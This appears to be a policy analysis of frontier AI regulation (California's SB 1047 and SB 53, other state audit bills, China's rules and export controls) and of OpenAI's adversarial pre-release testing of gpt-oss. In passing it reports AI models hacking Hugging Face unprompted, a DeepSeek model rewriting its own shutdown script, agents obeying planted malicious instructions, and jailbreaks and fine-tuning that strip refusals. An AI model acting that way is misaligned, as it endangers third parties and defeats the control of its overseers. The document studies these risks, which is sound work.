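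Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

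The bill contained its own version of marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other models covered by the bill did not count as "elsewhere". A developer therefore could not have excused a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous rival model, and the baseline would not have risen with each large new model.

### Copies, shutdown and liability

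Open-weight developers cared most about the bill's treatment of copies. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the duties that came with it. At the price per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that much computing would cost roughly $50 million, far more than most companies spend to adapt a model. The original developer would have remained responsible for unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some copies with less fine-tuning.

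The clause on fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes almost all of them, including any whose safeguards someone removed for a few dollars. This gap mattered less than it seems because the developer's testing procedure also had to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards.

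This testing duty affected open and closed models differently, although its wording did not distinguish between them. The developer of a closed model could rely on its filters and account bans to reduce the risk. An open-weight developer had to consider what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards. The bill did not ban publishing weights, but a developer could hardly have published a model that, after cheap fine-tuning, would give substantial help with a biological weapon.

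Despite its nickname, the "kill switch", the shutdown duty only required a developer to be able to stop training and all copies of the model under its own control. Copies on other people's computers were exempt, so an open-weight developer could comply, but the duty gave the public no protection from those copies.

The state's attorney general would have been the main enforcer. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive ones. A catastrophe would not by itself have proved a violation, because the bill required developers to take reasonable care. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer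 followed it, and how the developer compared with similar ones.

### Objections, amendments and the veto

Opponents focused on developers' responsibility for changes other people made to their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models, and that the bill would hold back open-source work and academic research. Meta argued that the bill would deter companies from publishing models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate uses rather than models.

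Ng's comparison suits most uses of a model but not the harms this bill covered. A motor contributes little to what makes a bomb dangerous, and the bill applied only where a model materially contributed to the harm. Li's objection is harder to answer. Reasonable care does not require foreseeing everything, but a company that earns little from giving a model away may withhold it rather than accept even a small chance of a large penalty, and the research and products that depend on the model would then be lost.

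OpenAI made the best-known prediction about relocation in an August 2024 letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they were based, and that the industry had made the same prediction about California's 2018 privacy law. That is a good answer about headquarters, but it does not address the prediction about publishing, since a developer could reduce its legal exposure by keeping its weights private or training a smaller model.

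Wiener also presented the bill as modest. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called it a "commonsense measure" to write into law what large AI companies had already promised. Under the bill, however, breaking those promises could have cost a company tens of millions of dollars, where before it risked only some damage to its reputation.

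LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August 2024. The changes limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. They also removed criminal penalties for false statements and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. A nine-member board replaced a planned oversight agency. Anthropic, which had proposed several of the August changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

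In his veto message, Newsom gave different reasons from those in OpenAI's letter. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether people used the systems in high-risk settings. He added that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

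The point about small models is sound, but it is a reason to test more models rather than exempt the largest ones. The point about high-risk settings applies well to an AI system that screens job applicants or helps to run a hospital, but poorly to biological weapons, since someone planning an attack can use an ordinary chatbot at home.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

SB 53 keeps the compute threshold from the earlier bill, which Newsom had criticised for relying on size, but drops the condition about training cost and adds one about revenue. According to National Law Review, anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer.

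| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same, for large developers |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but large developers publish their risk assessments |
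| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the report must include details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part.

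While SB 53 was still a bill, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that leading companies already published some of the required information in their voluntary safety policies. The law adds a requirement that large developers publish any important change to their policies, with reasons, so they can no longer abandon a policy quietly. It also lets the state fine them for breaking their own rules, though the fine is small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2%.

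Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying and dropped provisions on safety and liability. The biggest relief for open-weight developers is that the law imposes no special duty on them for what others do to a model after its release. A large developer could publish the weights of a model it had assessed as dangerous and still comply, provided its own safety policy allowed the release and it described the risk honestly.

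The thresholds leave further gaps. Training DeepSeek V3 took about one-thirtieth of the compute needed for SB 53 to apply. A well-funded start-up that gives its models away might train above the threshold and still earn less than $500 million. It would then have to publish the basic report and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety plan. A company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do, though it is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford the paperwork.

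The largest gap appeared when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack within 72 hours, though it could have disputed how much the risk had risen.

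### Did developers leave?

A proper test of the 2024 predictions would compare how many developers moved away, how many models they withheld and how much they spent on compliance, in California and elsewhere. The governor has offered much weaker evidence. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites the fact that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California as proof that growth and regulation are compatible. Newsom's veto message gave the same figure two years earlier, so either the number has hardly changed or nobody has updated it. Either way, it is weak evidence about the impact of a law that took effect in January 2026.

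The companies' conduct is more informative. OpenAI, which had warned of an exodus, asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, including attempts to get past another organisation's security. A company that found the law expensive would be unlikely to ask for its extension, although OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the hack. This evidence concerns large developers of closed models, so it does not show whether a smaller open-weight developer has decided against a release.

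Even a clear change in open-weight publishing would be hard to attribute to California. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. SB 53 was not yet law, and Meta had its own commercial and safety reasons for caution.

Even a perfect record under SB 53 would not show that SB 1047 would have been harmless. The displacement argument concerns rules burdensome enough to change behaviour, and SB 53 requires little more of the leading companies than they were already doing. It also omits the provisions of SB 1047 that worried open-weight developers, the release ban and the responsibility for modified copies. Opponents of SB 1047 have no better evidence, because the bill was vetoed before its effects could be observed.

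*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. If legislatures mostly pass rules that the largest companies accept, this selection effect will make the rules in force look cheap to comply with, regardless of what stricter ones would have cost.

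Newsom has since moved partway back towards the bill he vetoed. In September 2026, he told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

### How much outside testing is enough?

Since SB 53 passed, the argument between the states and the companies has shifted from whether developers should disclose their safety work to who should check it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes transparency duties much like California's. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the act originally required independent audits but lost that provision during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. AI Law Wiki records that the state enacted the amended version in March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027.

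Illinois kept the audits in its law, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. An outside auditor must check once a year whether a large developer follows its own safety policy. Trade groups objected that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled standards. California has begun to address that shortage with two laws signed in September 2026, which Xinhua reports set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors by 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

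A company can pass an audit of this kind by perfectly following a weak policy. Massachusetts has considered going further. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a state bill that included independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

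The state Senate then chose an even more frequent schedule. The amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require a large developer to publish a report on catastrophic risk at least every 180 days and undergo a yearly audit. Separately, independent evaluators would examine its models at least every 120 days. They would have access to its most capable models, judge whether its safeguards were adequate and publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The developer could pay them, but not on terms that depended on the result.

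Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI said the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the attacks lawmakers feared. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months.

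The delay is less certain than OpenAI suggests, because the amendment does not make developers wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. The reviews would still take up staff time and require access to sensitive material. The fixed schedule is the weak point on the test of necessity, because evaluators might examine a barely changed model three times in a year. Requiring an evaluation after each significant gain in capability could give as much information with less work.

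The schedule suits open-weight models least. The amendment does not require an evaluation before release, so if a developer publishes a new model the day after an evaluation ends, almost four months may pass before the next evaluation. A bad result then comes too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

The proposal may never become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported on 6 December that negotiators from the two chambers had been working on the wider economic development bill since 30 July. The House version contains no AI provisions. The bill will lapse if the chambers have not agreed by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

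## China's rise in open-weight AI and how China regulates it

The strongest open-weight models came from Meta until late 2024 and have come from China since 2025. Opponents of strict AI rules often cite this change as evidence that Western regulation has already shifted the lead to China. They are right only if Western safety rules caused the change and Chinese developers face weaker rules. The timing is strong evidence against the first claim. The second was mostly true in early 2025 but has become less so.

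### What DeepSeek R1 showed

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial. R1 is a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training made it more likely to repeat the steps that had led to correct answers.

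OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier, and kept its weights and full reasoning private. According to DeepSeek's paper, R1 solved 79.8% of problems in an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, but did slightly worse on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed.

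R1 showed that a Chinese developer could get within months of the leading American models in an important skill and was willing to give the result away. Its low cost was less remarkable than headlines suggested, because the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and excluded earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases.

### American rules in January 2025

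The United States had strict rules on chips and almost none on models. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, to stay within the limits, and sold it in China until the US government tightened them in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

No US federal law required developers to test a model or get permission before releasing it. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 told companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Llama 3.1 405B was below that threshold, and the order did not bar anyone from publishing a model. President Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out. A late Biden administration export rule would have required licences to send the weights of the largest closed models abroad, but it exempted published weights,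 and the new administration dropped it before companies had to comply. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The EU's duties for model developers did not begin until August 2025.

Expecting a rule can still change how developers behave. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, points to bills in Congress that would have allowed open release only for low-risk frontier models, and to state proposals to make developers liable for what others do with their models. It argues that such proposals deter open developers most, because a closed developer controls its model and can comply more easily. Closed developers do have that advantage, but the timing again doesn't fit the argument well. Meta published its largest Llama in July 2024, at the height of the dispute over SB 1047, and another generation of models in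 April 2025, after the veto, by which time DeepSeek had already caught up.

Better evidence of displacement came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model and some customers turned to Chinese ones. But China had gained its lead a year earlier, so the withdrawal can't explain it.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

The most convincing explanation for why Chinese companies publish their models' weights is commercial. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that a start-up with a strong open model attracts attention, and with it investors and staff. Chinese companies also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies supply the computing. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, can hope that people who build on them will also buy its cloud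 services. Open weights also avoid a problem of trust, since a bank that would never send customer data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines.

American chip controls made it hard for Chinese companies to serve users themselves, which gave them one more reason to release model weights for others to run. But the controls don't require any developer to make a model safer, so their side effects are weak evidence of what a testing or disclosure rule would do.

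AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad since R1 to lower prices and improving capabilities. Openness pushes prices down because any hosting company can offer the same model and must compete on price. But Chinese models are not always cheaper to use. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for a similar level of performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower total cost, since one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same task.

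The evidence for state support is weaker. Webster traces the official slogan "open source and openness" to China's national AI plan of 2017, and infers that Beijing has found the releases so far acceptable, since it could have stopped them. That does not show that Beijing directed them. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Official favour became more visible after R1's success, when Liang was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping in February 2025.

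### Meta's retreat

China's lead also grew because Meta, its main American rival, stepped back from open releases. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could publish Llama without losing revenue because it did not sell access to its models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta delayed its largest version, Behemoth. In July 2025 Zuckerberg warned that Meta would be careful about open-sourcing, citing "novel safety concerns" about superintelligence. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model it might keep closed and sell access to.

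AI Frontiers treats Meta's safety reasons as evidence that precaution is holding back open models at the frontier. Those reasons may be sincere, but Meta also had strong commercial reasons to change course. It was spending far more on AI than before, and rivals could build on whatever it gave away. Nobody outside Meta can say how much each reason counted. Meta changed course after DeepSeek had matched Llama, so the change helps explain how China kept the lead but not how it caught up.

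### Distillation

American companies and officials attribute China's progress in AI to copying through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer collects many questions, has the teacher answer them, throws out the poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest. This is much cheaper than developing the same skills through trial and error.

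DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how well smaller models can learn from a larger model's answers. The company fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems worked out with R1's help. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the competition problems on which R1 had scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved 47%. R1's licence allows anyone to train other models on its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

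OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the evidence "substantial", and in April a committee of the House of Representatives judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

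Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic alleged further industrial-scale attempts to distill its models. In response, Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation history, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. By the middle of that month, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

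DeepSeek denies deliberately training on OpenAI's answers. In the version of its paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, it said that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained text from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have absorbed some of their knowledge indirectly. R1 can't have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI did not show it to users. Neither DeepSeek's training data nor the American companies' account records are public, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

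The 150,000 exchanges alleged against DeepSeek equal less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own small models. But the number alleged against MiniMax is sixteen times the number of those DeepSeek examples, enough to matter a great deal if most of the answers were useful.

If all the allegations are true, distillation would explain part of how Chinese models came so close to American ones, but not why their developers released the weights. Safety rules do not enable distillation, which only requires that the original model be on sale. A safety measure that restricts access to the newest models may even slow distillation.

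### How large is China's lead?

CAISI's tests put numbers on the position in 2025. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in September and Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November, later that autumn. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

| Test | GPT-5 (US, closed) | gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | Kimi K2 Thinking (China, open-weight) | DeepSeek V3.1 (China, open-weight) | DeepSeek R1 (China, open-weight) |
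|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In CAISI's eight tests, Kimi beat GPT-5 on one and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven. Gpt-oss did better on the eighth, a set of hacking-competition tasks. Gpt-oss is also much smaller than Kimi, so the comparison slightly favors Kimi. Chinese models still improved quickly, with DeepSeek's score for repairing software more than doubling between January and August 2025.

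The US government had an interest in the outcome. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". The scores support his claim for closed models, but among open-weight models, Chinese ones led on most tests.

Models with higher scores did not always attract more users. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. But Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. A model that an ordinary company can run on its own hardware may attract more users than a better one that needs a rack of expensive chips. China was ahead on another measure of adoption, the number of modified versions. In August 2025 AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 models derived from Qwen, 140,000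 from Llama and 38,000 from those of the French company Mistral.

Chinese developers improved further in 2026. Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* in July that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had become the first Chinese language model to rank in the global top three on leading benchmarks. By 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it trailed the best closed models by about three months, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. On that measure, China led in open-weight models by about three months, a gap that one strong American release could close.

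### What China's 2023 rules control

China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the public in China. Providers must block content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those used in testing.

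The measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, which left a gap for open weights. A developer needed approval to run a chatbot in Shanghai, but the measures did not require it to test whether a model it published worldwide could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

CAISI's results reflect these priorities. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in the test when answering in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. An updated R1, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The difference in refusals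 matters more for casual misuse and for companies that deploy a model unmodified than for determined criminals, who can remove the refusals from any open-weight model they download.

In early 2025, China regulated political speech more strictly than the United States did, but neither Chinese rules nor American federal law required much of developers on dangerous capabilities. A developer therefore had no safety duties to escape by moving from one country to the other.

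Liability is another constraint. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers must take more care with more autonomous systems. This resembles the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, but that bill focuses on catastrophes.

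### Openness and control

On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness". In the same speech he called for greater awareness of risk and better measures against loss of control, and the 2023 rules likewise commit the state to give development and security equal weight. Some observers took Xi's remark on openness as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk, but Webster thought the government wanted both development and security and had not yet decided how to balance them.

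China showed signs of considering limits. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, as Zhipu is known abroad, about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, told Shen that China might decide such models were too dangerous to release, especially openly, once their hacking and biological risks approached those of the leading American models. Webster thinks that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could also change Beijing's mind. He doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the platforms they would have to use to organise.

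On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to register before exporting any of them until the final list takes effect. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry explains to journalists how the controls would work. Exporting technology that automatically generates malicious code would be illegal. Companies would need a licence to export AI tools for finding software flaws or to install a restricted model on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or another online service.

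Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from an account linked to the state broadcaster, lists some of the thresholds: more than 10^26 FLOP, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capabilities among the world's top ten. The compute threshold is the same as California's. The capability test, which the Western compute thresholds lack, could catch an efficient model that used little compute. China would also ban exports of models trained on what it classes as core national data, whatever their size.

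China's rules treat publishing weights favourably. They exempt technology that is already public, and companies that want to publish more would automatically receive licences almost as soon as they apply. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

This design is odd as a safety measure, because a company that installs a powerful model for one foreign customer may face a full review, while a company that releases the same model to everyone gets a licence automatically. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since it protects technology that China could sell and keeps the influence China gains from free models. The licensing system still matters for safety because the ministry will know in advance what companies plan to publish. If it changes its mind about a model,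 it can stop issuing the licence automatically without a new law.

### DeepSeek's conditions for release

The companies have moved further than the state. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, the company will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The rating depends on how the model compares with others:

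| Level in a risk area | Comparison | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than leading closed ones | Comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

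Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and in 40% without them.

The policy is a version of marginal risk and has the same weakness. Each L2 model that DeepSeek or a rival publishes raises the baseline, so a later model of nearly the same strength counts as L1 and gets only the standard procedure. One careless release anywhere in the world would relax the conditions for later models. The L3 standard doesn't shift this way because models must stay below a fixed red line. Extending that requirement to every level would fix this weakness.

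DeepSeek also judges its own compliance with its safety policy. The policy relies on expert judgement where it could have set numerical limits, and it does not commit the company to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. California, by comparison, can fine large developers for breaking their published safety plans.

MiniMax has begun to withhold capabilities too. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that the company restricted some abilities in the public version of M4, its new 2.7-trillion-parameter model, and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes, found serious unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked the company's own systems. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a state newspaper. It does not show how well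 the restrictions resist fine-tuning, and they will have little effect if users can easily restore the missing abilities.

These steps are evidence against the view that Chinese developers publish whatever they like. They also suggest that displacement has limits, because Chinese developers face some of the same dangers as American ones and have begun to respond in similar ways. But their restrictions are new and mostly voluntary, and a company that falls behind could drop them.

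### Limiting chips instead of releases

The United States cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it can make the next model harder to train. AsiaOne reports that chip controls have helped to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them. For example, because the controls covered shipments, companies moved computing abroad by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

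A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close that route. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

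To see what such a delay could mean, suppose a company's new model is three months behind the frontier at release and the frontier advances steadily. If the company releases its next model six months later, the gap will have grown to nine months by then and averaged six. With a year between releases, the gap grows to fifteen months and averages nine. The real effect would probably be smaller, since users can switch to other developers' models in the meantime. Moonshot also has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

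Chip controls act before a model exists, so they avoid the problem that published weights cannot be recalled. But they slow medical models as much as dangerous ones, do nothing about weights already in circulation, and give developers no reward for testing carefully. They also leave Chinese companies with less computing power to serve their own customers, which strengthens one of the motives for publishing weights.

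## Testing OpenAI's gpt-oss before its open release

Sixteen months before DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights, OpenAI made a similar comparison for a model it was about to publish. On 5 August 2025 it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. Before the release, its researchers tested marginal risk directly by training copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them, then comparing those copies with models people could already use.

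The law would probably not have required OpenAI's pre-release testing of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. Meta used about 31 million hours on the same processors to train Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, gpt-oss-120b used roughly 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

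### An attacker with a large budget

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will download the weights and change them. The OpenAI team therefore asked whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to the level that OpenAI calls High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

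High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help that they couldn't get elsewhere towards creating a known biological threat.

The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, which reduced its general ability only slightly, and then trained separate copies further in biology and in hacking. OpenAI kept these copies private.

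For comparison they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent an attacker who had found a way round its safeguards.

### What the tests found

In the table, a "strong expert" is one who scored better than about 80% of the scientists tested.

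| Biology test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the three open-weight rivals |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, about level with Kimi K2 |
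| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts, clearly above the open-weight rivals |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the know-how questions and did worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found the model similar to o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. The model had broad knowledge but was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even though the researchers had added training to improve this.

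The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. On contest problems of professional difficulty, the fine-tuned copy scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack unaided in any of five simulated computer networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each contest problem to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but probably not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

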